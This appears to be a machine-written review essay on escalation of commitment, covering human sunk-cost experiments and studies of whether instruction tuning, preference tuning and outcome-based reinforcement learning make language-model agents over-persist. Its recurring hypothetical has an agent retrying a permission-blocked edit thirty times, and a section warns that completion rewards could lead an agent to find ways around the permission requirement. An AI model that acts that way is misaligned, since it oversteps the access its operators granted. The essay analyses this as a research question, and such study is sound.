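# Whether post-training and agentic reinforcement learning remove or instill human-like persistence in AI models

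## Escalation of commitment and the stages of model training

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to invest more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested or decided. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it in people since the 1970s, mostly with invented business cases. It now matters for AI because language models learn from text that people wrote, and because companies run these models as agents, which work through a task over many steps by issuing commands and reading the results.

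Suppose an engineer asks such an agent to repair a nightly backup job. The fault is in a configuration file that belongs to another account, and the agent doesn't have permission to change it. The agent tries to edit the file, and the operating system blocks the change. It tries again with a different editor, then with a script, then with the original command. After thirty attempts it is still trying, though nothing since the first few failures has suggested that another attempt could work.

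Engineers often want an agent to persist, in the sense of continuing after setbacks. This case is over-persistence, which means continuing after the available evidence shows that further effort cannot succeed or is not worthwhile. The inheritance hypothesis explains the behavior as human escalation learned from text. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) proposes the general mechanism, in which text written by people can carry human behavioral tendencies that models trained on it then reproduce. The training-pressure hypothesis puts the cause later, in training that rewards completion but not justified stopping. On that account, the thirty attempts already made do not make the agent any more willing to try again.

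An instruction to disregard past effort ought to help if the model learned escalation of commitment from human text. If the rewards in reinforcement learning produced it, however, that instruction does not address the cause, and the developer has to change which behavior is rewarded.

### What counts as escalation

The term "escalation of commitment" often covers two effects. The sunk cost effect occurs when unrecoverable past spending changes the decision to continue, with future prospects held fixed. The responsibility effect occurs when deciders commit more strongly to a failing choice they made themselves than to one someone else made. A new manager who keeps funding an inherited, failing project because of the millions already spent shows the sunk cost effect but not the responsibility effect.

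Both are errors by the same standard, the economist's rule of deciding on the margin, which Heath (1995) describes as weighing future costs against future benefits and ignoring past ones. Let *p* be the chance that further work succeeds, *V* the value of success, *c* the cost of the remaining work, and *S* the value of the best alternative, which may be to stop and report. Continuing makes sense when *pV* − *c* is greater than *S*. The amount already spent is not part of the rule, but it can matter indirectly if it is evidence about *p* or *c*. Much of the debate over human escalation is about how often it is.

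### The experiments of 1976 and 1985

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, ran the founding experiment on 240 business students, who played an executive in a company with falling income. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while the others learned that someone else had already chosen. All then saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or kept losing money. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave the most to the division funded first when it had failed and they had picked it themselves. After good results, it made no difference who had picked it.

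The company had spent the same $10 million in every condition, so the experiment isolates the responsibility effect. It does not measure the effect of sunk cost, but later writers often cite it for both.

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), the standard source on the effect of past spending, reports ten experiments. In its best-known questionnaire, the reader is president of an airline that has put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. The project is 90% complete when a competitor brings out a radar-proof plane that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish. In a parallel version, nobody has spent anything yet, and an employee suggests using the last $1 million of research funds on the same plane; 10 of 60 students agreed. Another version raised that sum to $10 million, in case students had thought a $1 million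 plane would be shoddy, and 10 of 60 again agreed. Students who were told the money had already been spent also rated the plane's chance of financial success higher, at 41 on a 100-point scale against 34.

Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment. They randomly assigned the first 60 buyers of season tickets at a university theater to pay the full $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7, and then counted ticket stubs. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 in the $2 discount group and 3.29 in the $7 discount group. The experiment is valuable because it measured real behavior with real money, but the statistical evidence is weak. The differences were significant at the usual threshold only on one-tailed tests, the two discounts had about the same effect, and the groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

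In another of Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires, the reader has bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, expects to enjoy Wisconsin more, and finds that both fall on the same weekend. Only 28 of 61 students chose Wisconsin, which Arkes and Blumer attribute to the larger sum spent on Michigan. In a second version, the reader has paid for neither trip but has won a choice between them. The split was nearly the same, with 44 students choosing Michigan and 42 choosing Wisconsin. Arkes and Blumer treat the comparison as a test of personal involvement, but it also suggests that many students preferred the more expensive trip whether or not anyone had already paid for it.

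Teaching students about sunk costs did not help. About a third of the economics students who had covered the topic that semester chose Michigan, as did about a third of the psychology students who had never taken an economics course.

### How well the findings have held up

On balance, studies suggest that past investment does increase escalation of commitment. A 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies found strong evidence that larger earlier investments of money and time are associated with more escalation. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a skeptical essay, interprets the same meta-analysis as evidence that "sunk cost" behavior is several behaviors with different causes, some of them reasonable. Both interpretations seem right, and neither gives a single number for the strength of the tendency.

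In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated a 2001 set of studies by Soman, using 821 American participants. They measured effects with a coefficient that runs from 0 (no association) to 1. In a choice between projects, money already spent had an effect of 0.23, compared with 0.32 in the original. Time already spent had an effect of 0.32, compared with 0.02 in the original. These effects are modest, and the difference Soman found between money and time in that task did not replicate.

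Staw's result has replicated less well. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) gave his case to Polish speakers and found no escalation among the 365 analyzed. Participants put more money into whichever division looked more promising. The sample was about one and a half times the size of Staw's, but the study dropped a step in which students responsible for the first choice justified it in writing, and it did not check that participants had understood the case. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this failure and a mixed result from Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022). A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support. Białek and colleagues note that earlier attempts found escalation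 in simulated managerial decisions but not in a marketing setting, and among German but not Chinese participants.

In an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, the same people showed a sunk cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and a reversed one when they made actual choices. Testing a language model only with written scenarios may therefore not reveal how it behaves when it makes actual choices.

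Effort is the form of investment closest to an agent's thirty attempts, but the evidence for its effect was weak until recently. Cunha and Caldieraro reported in 2009 that people stuck with an inferior product when choosing it had taken more mental work, but Otto's direct replications failed in 2010. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) think that the earlier studies looked at the wrong kind of decision. A person choosing between two finished products ends up with something either way, but in what they call a progress decision, a person who stops gets nothing for the earlier work.

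In one study, participants chose whether to solve an arithmetic problem to advance a "project" with a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of paying out. Some projects then required another problem, and participants could continue or abandon the project. When participants had already solved a problem for a project, their odds of taking on another were about 4.5 times higher in a laboratory group of 36 and about 8 times higher in an online group of 89. The difficulty of the earlier problem affected this choice only when the next problem was hard.

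People who had done more work had also spent more time, and Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two. Only people willing to start a project reached the later choice, which may exaggerate the difference from fresh projects. Still, the backup repair is a progress decision, so this is the human result on which a test of agents should be based.

### Why people escalate, and when they may be right to

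Staw explains escalation as self-justification, in which people invest more to make their earlier decision look sensible to themselves and others. This predicts that people will invest more when they were responsible for that decision, but it predicts little else, so the explanation depends on a result that replicates unevenly. Arkes and Blumer found only equivocal support for it. When they rewrote their airline case in the third person, so that it described a company's decision, the share of people willing to finish the plane fell from 41 of 48 to 37 of 58, which is still a majority.

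They preferred another explanation, that people dislike waste and dislike looking wasteful. In one of their cases, students imagined having two identical TV dinners, bought for $3 and $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but of the 23 who did, 21 chose to eat the $5 dinner. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, a registered report, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three later studies of waste by Arkes and judged two of the replications successful. In one of the scenarios that replicated, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason. In another, they did not put maximizing utility first.

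Thaler gave a more formal account, drawing on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's description of choice under risk, in which each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Let *L*(*x*) be the pain of losing *x*. Suppose two friends have tickets to a football game, one free and one bought for *p*, and a blizzard begins. Suppose also that the pleasure of the game exactly equals *L*(*c*), the pain of sitting through the storm, so the friend with the free ticket is indifferent between going and staying home. The friend who paid feels −*L*(*p*) at home and *L*(*c*) − *L*(*c* + *p*) at the game. Because *L* grows more slowly as losses increase, *L*(*c* + *p*) is less than *L*(*c*) + *L*(*p*), so going feels less bad than staying home and the friend who paid goes to the game.

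Reputation gives people a reason to escalate even when they haven't miscalculated. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports that observers saw people who escalated as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making* (Mattei, 2026) concludes from three preregistered studies that escalation fades once the audience or the obligation disappears. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* proposes that bad news may also prompt an urge to do something, no matter what.

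The students may have been influenced by how close the project was to completion rather than by the money already spent. The airline that has spent $10 million is also 90% finished, so their answers don't reveal which fact mattered. Researchers who later varied spending and completion separately came to doubt that sunk cost effects are as robust as the early studies implied. The same problem arises with agents, because an agent that has worked longer has usually also made more progress.

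The inheritance hypothesis can be true even if none of these causes operates inside a model, which has no savings and may have no reputation to protect. It is enough that the choices they produce in people appear throughout the model's training text. That text also contains many warnings against the sunk cost fallacy, so it is not obvious in advance what a model would inherit.

Critics of the idea reply that much apparent escalation is sound judgment. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* relies on McAfee and colleagues, who argued in 2007 that past investment usually gives information about what remains to be done. If a fault must be in one of ten files, the chance of finding it in the first is one in ten. After nine clean files, it must be in the tenth, so quitting then would be absurd. Changing projects also has drawbacks, and people who never finish anything never learn how good their choices were.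 The essay adds that escalation tends to shrink in experiments where participants can learn from the results.

The reply is strong against loose anecdotes but weaker against experiments that state the odds of success. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel told half of their participants the exact probability that a project would succeed, which left little room to infer anything from past spending. Those participants still showed the sunk cost effect.

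For agents, this reply helps identify when persistence should count as a failure. Nine files processed without errors raise the chance of success on the next try, while nine permission errors lower it. The opposite mistake is abandoning a good course too early, which *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes as equally common in sequential investment and much less studied. A test of escalation that ignored this mistake would give a perfect score to a useless model that quit at every setback.

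### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, developers train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict each next word or fragment of a word. The resulting base model continues the text it is given in the same manner, but does not reliably follow requests. If models pick up the human tendency to escalate commitment from human writing, they should pick up most of it during pretraining.

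Instruction tuning trains a model further on example instructions and responses so that it follows requests. The model still learns by imitation, but from a much narrower set of texts, in which a helpful assistant does what someone asks. Few people writing such examples would have a reason to show an assistant putting more resources into a failing plan because of what it had already spent. They may also seldom show one that stops and says the job cannot be done.

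Preference tuning moves the model toward responses that human or AI raters prefer. Raters compare answers to the same request, and the developer trains on those comparisons, either directly or through a second model that predicts the ratings. The effect on persistence depends on the raters, since some will reward a frank admission of failure and others a show of effort.

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, sometimes over hundreds of steps, and a checker scores only the final result, such as whether tests pass. The training algorithm then makes all the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely, including pointless retries. Unless the designer has provided for it, an attempt that ends in an accurate report that the task is impossible scores the same as any other failure, and this equal scoring would create the pressure to continue.

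Post-training covers all training after pretraining. Developers mix and repeat its stages, so a released model rarely shows the effects of one stage in isolation.

### Changing method and giving up

The agent in the backup case has more than two options. It could change method, which means dropping one way of doing a task while still pursuing it. For example, it could ask the file's owner to make the edit, or set up the backup through a different service that doesn't require changing the file. It could also give up the task by ending the attempt and reporting that the job is not done.

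People find it hard to change their method even when their goal stays the same. *Doubling-back aversion* (Dolan, 2025) describes a series of studies in which many participants stayed on a longer route to a goal rather than retrace their steps to a shortcut, although going back would have saved time and effort.

An agent might readily change methods and still never give up on the task. In the backup case, this could be worse than repeating the same method, because after enough refusals the untried methods include ways around the permission requirement. Rewards for finished work would favor this pattern, since a new method may earn the reward and giving up never does. By contrast, a person who escalates commitment in the usual sense sticks with the failing method as well as the goal. Measurements that don't separate abandoning a method from abandoning the task would hide this difference.

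### Four tests

The hypotheses make different predictions in four kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | If the model inherited human escalation | If rewards for completion are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vary past investment and hold the future fixed | More past investment, more continuing | No difference |
| Vary who made the failing choice | Stronger commitment to the model's own choice | No difference |
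| Compare the same model before and after a training stage | The tendency is already there in the base model | The tendency appears or grows with outcome-based reinforcement learning |
| Vary whether stopping is an accepted outcome | Any drop is largest where past investment is large | Continuing drops at every level of past investment |

It is hard to vary past investment without also changing future prospects. An experimenter has to state the chance of success, as Arkes and Hutzel did, and keep the remaining work and the degree of completion the same across conditions. Experiments on models have a further problem, because a longer history of effort is also a longer input, and length alone can change a model's output. An equally long record of unrelated work would serve as a control.

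An experimenter can vary who made the choice by showing a model the same failed plan either as its own earlier message or as a colleague's. Staw's result replicates unevenly in people, so a null result here would be weak evidence against inheritance. A clear positive result would be harder to explain with the training-pressure hypothesis.

Comparing a model across training stages is the closest to a direct test of where escalation of commitment originates, but it requires intermediate versions of the model, which developers often don't release. It also requires a question that a base model can handle, such as a story to complete instead of an instruction to follow. The tendency could be present in the base model and grow under reward, so both hypotheses could be partly right.

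Telling the model that it may stop is the easiest change to test, but its effect is also the easiest to misread, because people respond to it too. Simonson and Staw (1992) reasoned that people should escalate less when withdrawing does less harm to their self-image and to how others see them. If a model continues less often after the engineer writes "it is fine to report that this cannot be done", the result is therefore compatible with either hypothesis, and the experimenter has to vary past investment at the same time to tell them apart. The engineer's sentence also changes only the instructions, not the rewards that shaped the model. A full test would train two copies of a model and reward only one of them for stopping when stopping is right.

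## What instruction tuning does to biases learned from human text

Pretraining text contains many examples of people who escalate their commitment to a struggling effort. Founders recall nearly quitting but carrying on, generals in novels send more troops to a lost position, and car owners on forums say they can't sell now because they have just paid for a new gearbox. The same data includes economics textbooks and management advice that warn against the sunk cost fallacy. A base model's output depends on what kind of text the prompt resembles. It is likely to continue a story about a proud executive with another round of funding, but to answer an exam question about a company that has spent $10 million by saying that the $10 million doesn't matter.

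A base model may therefore have learned the behavior, the warning against it, or both, and a test that used only one style of prompt could miss one of them. Models copy habits closely when the training text is simple enough to check. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models trained on a scripted player's games changed tools after a failure about as often as the player had. Ordinary pretraining text has no single author, so nobody knows what rate of escalation a model should copy from it.

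After instruction tuning, the model writes as an assistant. That role is closer to advice than to memoir, which is a reason to expect the model to warn against the sunk cost fallacy rather than commit it when a user describes a textbook case. That reason is weaker when an agent has tried thirty times to repair a backup, because nothing in its record looks like an economics question. Tuning could also increase the bias, because people write many of the example answers and may bring their own biases to them. A tuned model also follows questions better, which could reveal a tendency that the base model had but couldn't show.

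### Stronger biases in tuned models

Early evidence suggested that instruction tuning makes human biases stronger in models. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with their tuned versions on three biases, none of which was the sunk cost effect. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one with a higher expected value. Belief bias is judging whether an argument is logically valid by whether its conclusion is believable. The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly inferior third option changes the choice between the first two.

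Each test has a control version and a treatment version. For the certainty effect, the control offers $4,000 with a 20% chance or $3,000 with a 25% chance. The treatment offers $4,000 with an 80% chance or $3,000 for sure. The first option has the higher expected value both times, but people tend to switch to the second when it becomes certain. The bias score is how often the model picks the answer the bias favors in the treatment, minus how often it picks that answer in the control. A model that picks it 90% of the time in the treatment and 70% in the control scores 0.20. Scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's choices shift in the same direction as people's.

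| Base model and tuned version | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci, text-davinci-003 | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.00 to 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.65 |
| T5, Flan-T5 | 0.09 to 0.17 | −0.03 to 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.03 to 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

The GPT-3 family also had an intermediate version, text-davinci-002, which Itzhak and colleagues treat as instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference tuning. It already scored 0.55 for belief bias on invalid arguments, but only 0.24 for the certainty effect. If that classification is right, instruction tuning accounts for most of the increase in belief bias, and preference tuning for most of the increase in the certainty effect.

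The decoy results are less consistent and are hard to describe as a stronger human bias. In Flan-T5, a decoy meant to favor the cheaper product moved choices toward it by 0.20, but a decoy meant to favor the more expensive product moved choices away from it by 0.18. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed nearly the reverse pattern.

The larger difficulty is that the base models' near-zero scores are ambiguous. A model that answers at random picks each option equally often in both versions and scores zero, as a perfectly consistent reasoner would. Itzhak and colleagues also measured the two groups differently. The tuned models wrote out their choice, but the base models tended to respond with further questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities each base model assigned to a fixed set of answers. Some of the rise in scores from base to tuned models may therefore reflect the models becoming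 able to do the task at all.

### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky returned to the question with a better experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They distinguish the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining from the observed bias in its answers. Tuning might create the observed bias, or it might only reveal the latent one. To find out which, they needed base models that had public training data and whose tuned versions were biased in different ways.

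Instruction tuning doesn't always make a model more like people. After tuning, T5-11B scored 0.17 for the certainty effect and 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments. OLMo-7B moved away from the human pattern on both, from 0.00 to −0.13 for the certainty effect and from 0.04 to −0.32 for belief bias. However, its belief bias on invalid arguments rose from 0.00 to 0.53.

Itzhak and colleagues first measured how much bias scores depend on the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of some weights. They tuned each base model three times on the same data, changing only the seed, and measured 32 biases each time. On average, the bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. A few varied enormously. T5's score for in-group bias, which is favoring members of one's own group, was −0.04, −0.08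 and 0.67 in three runs on the same dataset. Averages over the three runs correlated with the scores of the original, fully tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. When a study tests only one tuned version of a model, whether it finds a bias may therefore depend on the seed.

In the second step, which they call cross-tuning, Itzhak and colleagues swapped the datasets. OLMo's original instruction data was Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant. T5's was Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks in a single question-and-answer format. The researchers tuned each base model on each dataset with three seeds, producing twelve models. Models that share a dataset should have similar biases if the instruction data produces those biases, while models that share a base should have similar biases if the base model determines them.

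To measure resemblance, they treated each model's 32 bias scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They then divided the points into two groups, first by base model and then by dataset, and asked which division fitted better. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the other models in its group and *b* its average distance to the models in the other group. The model's score is

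(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*),

and the silhouette score is the average over all models. It is near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

Grouping by base model gave 0.104, grouping by dataset gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. When Itzhak and colleagues shuffled the labels 100 times, only the base-model grouping beat chance on this measure. They repeated the analysis with 6,000 finer scores per model, one for each scenario within each bias. Grouping by base model again scored higher than grouping by dataset, at 0.066 against 0.034, but this time both beat chance. A clustering algorithm without access to the labels sorted all but two of the models by base model.

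The same pattern appeared in six models that other groups had made from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, another conversation dataset. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were clustered by base model and 0.014 when they were clustered by dataset.

The ranking is convincing, but the effect is small. On average, two models with the same base were about 11% closer together than two with different bases, and two with the same dataset were about 4% closer than two with different datasets. Most of the variation between models remains unexplained. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the primary source of the biases, but a silhouette score of 0.1 seems too low to support that claim.

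"Pretraining" also covers everything that differs between OLMo and T5, including their architecture and how they divide text into pieces, so the experiment doesn't establish the inheritance hypothesis's claim that the human text is responsible. Itzhak and colleagues considered a direct test, pretraining the same architecture on different texts and then tuning every copy in the same way, but ruled it out as too costly.

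Their tuning method may have understated the effect instruction data can have, because they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The Llama2 and Mistral models partly reduce this concern, since their makers had tuned all the weights.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. The base versions of OLMo and T5 scored close to zero on the biases in the published comparison, as the base models had in 2023. The later study found that the base model influences which biases appear after tuning. A developer who tested only the base model could miss those biases.

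### Whether the result covers escalation

The 2025 set does include escalation of commitment, taken from a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. The benchmark tests 30 biases in 200 invented management scenarios, with five variations of each. A model answers a neutral version and a version meant to trigger the bias, and its score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. In the anchoring test, for example, the triggering version first mentions an irrelevant figure of 74%. A model that allocates 40% of a budget without the figure and 50% with it scores 0.20.

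Even so, the clustering result supports only an indirect inference about escalation. Itzhak and colleagues found an average escalation score close to zero for every combination of base model and dataset, within the range they treat as indistinguishable from no bias. Because this score hardly differs between models, it does little to separate the clusters, so the separation must come mostly from other biases. They also published no escalation score for either base model, so the scores after instruction tuning can't be compared with scores from before it.

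A tuned model could score near zero for several reasons. Its base model may never have learned to escalate in response to such questions, or it may have learned to and then lost the tendency in tuning. The tendency might also survive but not appear in a short management quiz. Or the effect may be real but small. Itzhak and colleagues count scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as neutral, a cutoff they derived by assuming the largest possible spread in the answers, so a modest effect could fall within that range. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk cost effect in the tuned model gpt-oss-120B, but this result alone also can't show what the base model would have done.

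### Preference tuning can weaken a bias or add one

Preference tuning can move a model away from human habits as well as toward them. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied whether language models share the biases that survey wording produces in people. People tend to agree with whatever statement they read, for instance, and they answer differently when a question asks about "forbidding" something instead of "not allowing" it. The researchers wrote 2,578 pairs of original and modified questions and collected 50 answers to each question from nine models. These included three sizes of Llama 2, each as a base model and as a chat model with instruction tuning and preference tuning.

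The chat models generally reacted less to the modified wording. The allow/forbid change moved the three base models by 60, 55 and 42 points, but moved the chat models by no more than about 7, which was not statistically significant. This does not show that tuning removed a human bias, because the base models had moved in the opposite direction from people. Answer order is a better example of a human bias being removed. The two smaller base models had a strong bias in the human direction, of 25 and 46 points, and their chat versions had a weaker one in the reverse direction, of about 9 or 10 points. One bias grew. When a survey drops the middle option from a scale, people move to the mild options beside it, and all three chat models did so more than their base versions.

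Typing errors, which don't change people's answers, affected models' answers more after tuning. Where both versions of a model reacted significantly to scrambled or mistyped words, the chat version reacted more in 23 of 29 cases, and its reaction was 81% larger on average. Tjuatja and colleagues saw no clear effect of instruction tuning alone in Solar, a version of the largest Llama 2 model that had no preference tuning, so they attribute the changes mainly to preference tuning. If a few misspelled words can shift a tuned model's answers, a long record of failed attempts in a test of escalation might also shift them for reasons unrelated to past investment.

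Preference tuning can also pass on a bias that raters share. In the usual method, a developer fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*, by assuming that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

The number β describes how reliably raters choose the better answer. Developers normally give it one fixed value, treating raters' mistakes as random. But a cognitive bias pushes many raters in the same direction on the same question, so the mistakes it causes aren't random.

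In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) simulated what happens when raters tend to prefer biased answers. They took the least and most biased answers to each question in the Malberg benchmark, excluding questions on stereotyping. They then generated artificial ratings that ranked the more biased answer higher three times out of four, fitted a reward model to these ratings, and used reinforcement learning to train Mistral-7B to earn high scores from it. The model gave the less biased answer 42.4% of the time before this training and about 1.8% of the time afterwards.

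The model became far more biased than its raters. In the formula, with β set to 1, a preference of three to one corresponds to a difference in reward of ln 3, or about 1.1. Reinforcement learning moves the model toward whichever answer has the higher reward, rather than reproducing the raters' split, and only a weak penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. A 75% majority among the raters can therefore become near-unanimity in the model. When the simulated raters were evenly divided, the trained model gave the less biased answer 47.9% of the time, so the increase in bias came from the raters' consistent preference for the more biased answer.

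Horter and colleagues also tested a remedy. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the likelihood that bias influenced each rating, and training then uses a lower β for suspect ratings. With the same three-to-one ratings, the share of less biased answers rose to 67.6%. The remedy depends on the judge recognizing the bias. For the four biases on which the judge did little better than guessing, the improvement was at most one percentage point.

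The benchmark includes escalation of commitment, and the study's smaller set of 205 questions includes the sunk cost fallacy, but the main figures pool all the biases. The simulated raters were also much more uniform than real ones are likely to be, and the model only had to choose between A and B. The study shows one way preference tuning could instill escalation in a model that hadn't learned it in pretraining. It gives no evidence that real raters favor escalation, though they might, since observers in Dorison's experiments trusted people more when they escalated.

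### One model at four points in its training

The developers of OLMo-3-7B released it at four points in its training: as a base model, after instruction tuning, after preference tuning, and finally after outcome-based reinforcement learning. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave all four versions a short puzzle about changing method after a failure.

In the puzzle, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and there are two tools at hand. One is the familiar choice, such as a key, and the other might be a hammer. The model reads a record in which someone has already tried the key, with the result "Nothing happens." The instructions explain that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then compare the probability that the model gives to using the hammer next, *p*(*A*), with the probability it gives to using the key again, *p*(*D*).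 The switch probability is

*s* = *p*(*A*) / (*p*(*A*) + *p*(*D*)).

Post-training made the model switch more readily after one failure. The final version switched 95% of the time when the link between obstacle and tool was weak in its prior knowledge, and 74% of the time when the link was strong. Across the nine obstacle-tool pairings, the rank correlation between link strength and switching was −0.97. Post-training also widened the difference between the strongest and weakest links, from a factor of about 2 in the base model to more than 6,000 in the final model.

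This counts against the idea that post-training makes a model cling to a failing method, at least for this model and a single failure. It doesn't follow that the final model decides better. One failure is poor evidence that a key has stopped working if keys fail a fifth of the time anyway. Suppose that one lock in 20 has really changed. After a single failure, the chance that this is such a lock is

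0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.21,

and trying the key again is still the better bet. Under that assumption, a model that switches 74% or 95% of the time is abandoning a good method too soon.

The measurement has other limits. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues note that the models were already less likely to abandon a strongly linked tool before anything had failed, which accounts for part of the effect. The puzzle was also presented as a chat, which suits the tuned versions better than the base model. None of the four versions could play whole games reliably, so the result concerns single decisions that the researchers set up. The final version won 60% of the ordinary games, and nearly all its losses came from replies that weren't valid actions. The model could switch tools but not give up the task, and one failed turn of a key involves almost no investment.

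Two other studies of the same family differ on how much the later stages matter. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a total bias proportion of 17.8% in the base version of OLMo-3-7B, 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after preference tuning and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. The component it labels deep made up 9.8 percentage points in the base model and stayed close to that level, while the component it labels shallow accounted for most of the later growth. On these figures, the largest increase came with instruction tuning, and smaller increases followed at each later stage.

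*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found no systematic change in choices between risky options from either preference tuning or the final reinforcement learning. It suggests that the first round of instruction tuning may explain most of the difference between OLMo 3's conversational and reasoning versions. This finding and the pooled trend may both hold, since a pooled measure can rise while one kind of choice stays the same. For the same reason, neither shows whether escalation follows the pooled trend.

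### The missing measurement

None of these studies reports an escalation or sunk cost score for the same model before and after instruction tuning. The OLMo 3 checkpoints make that comparison feasible, and the problems with the earlier work suggest how to design it. The prompt would be a story that stops just before a manager decides whether to continue a project, and only the money already spent would vary. The experimenter would compare the probabilities of two fixed endings, one where the manager continues and one where she stops. All four checkpoints would be tested this way, so that a change in measurement couldn't be mistaken for a change in the model.

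The design also needs a check on whether the base model understands the story. A separate set of prompts would raise the stated chance of success from 10% to 90%. If the ending in which the manager continues didn't become more likely, finding that past spending had no effect wouldn't be evidence that the model lacks the human tendency.

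## How tuned models answer the classic escalation tests

Most tests of escalation in language models use models that have finished post-training. These tests can show whether a tuned model still answers as people do, but not which stage of training produced the answer. Tuned models mostly don't escalate on the written business cases that made students escalate. The exceptions are prompts that add a partner or a troubled character, and a game in which the model has to choose repeatedly.

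### Staw's case with a model as the executive

Barkett and colleagues adapted Staw's experiment in 6,500 trials of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. In the first of their four studies, the model played Staw's financial executive. In half of the 2,000 trials, it first used ten years of figures to choose whether to fund Consumer Products or Industrial Products, while in the other half a predecessor had made that choice. After seeing good or bad results, it divided a second sum of $20 million between the two.

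| Who chose the division funded first | Given to it after bad results | Given to it after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Staw's students gave the most money to a failed division they had picked themselves, whereas the model gave that division the least. The division's results account for 89% of the variation in the model's allocations, and the interaction between results and responsibility accounts for well under 1%. Always giving about three-quarters of the money to whichever division has the better recent figures would reproduce nearly the whole table.

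The difference between $4.65 million and $5.18 million is statistically clear, but we can't tell what caused it. Staw had students write their names on each page of the case to make them feel responsible. Barkett and colleagues instead told the responsible model that senior management was watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. That warning could make a model more careful with a failing division even if having chosen the division had no effect. The study shows that the human pattern is missing from this model's answers, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern is reversed.

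In the second study, also of 2,000 trials, the model was an adviser. A vice president had made the first investment and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to switch. After bad results, the model endorsed reinvesting in 0 of 500 trials. The other figures are hard to reconcile with the first study. After good results, the model endorsed reinvesting in the recovering division only 5.6% of the time and leaving it 85.8% of the time. After bad results, it endorsed a switch in only 12.6% of trials. Read literally, these figures mean the model endorsed leaving successful divisions far more often than failing ones. The scoring may not match its description, so even the zero deserves some caution.

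### Two models deciding together

The third study tested for escalation in a conversation between two models, which exchanged three rounds of messages before a final decision. In all 500 trials, the models were responsible for a division that had failed. When a vice president made the decision after hearing from an assistant, 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) ended in escalation. When two peers decided jointly, 249 of 251 (99.2%) did.

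If escalation here means giving the failing division most of the money, both rates are much higher than in the first study. In that study's matching condition, the failing division never received more than $8 million of the $20 million.

The study can't show that commitment caused the change, because it has no trials with good results and none in which the pair inherited someone else's choice. Perhaps one peer proposes backing a division and the other agrees, regardless of earlier results. If so, peers who had inherited the failing division would back it just as often.

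The published figures also conflict. The results list the average share given to Consumer Products as 0.462 in the first version and 0.992 in the second, the same numbers as the escalation rates. They list the overall average as 0.487, but two groups of almost equal size with those averages would give 0.728. The discussion section lists this study among those in which the model behaved rationally. The 99.2% figure is a good reason to repeat the experiment with controls, but it isn't yet a reliable estimate of how often pairs of models escalate.

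### The executive with everything at stake

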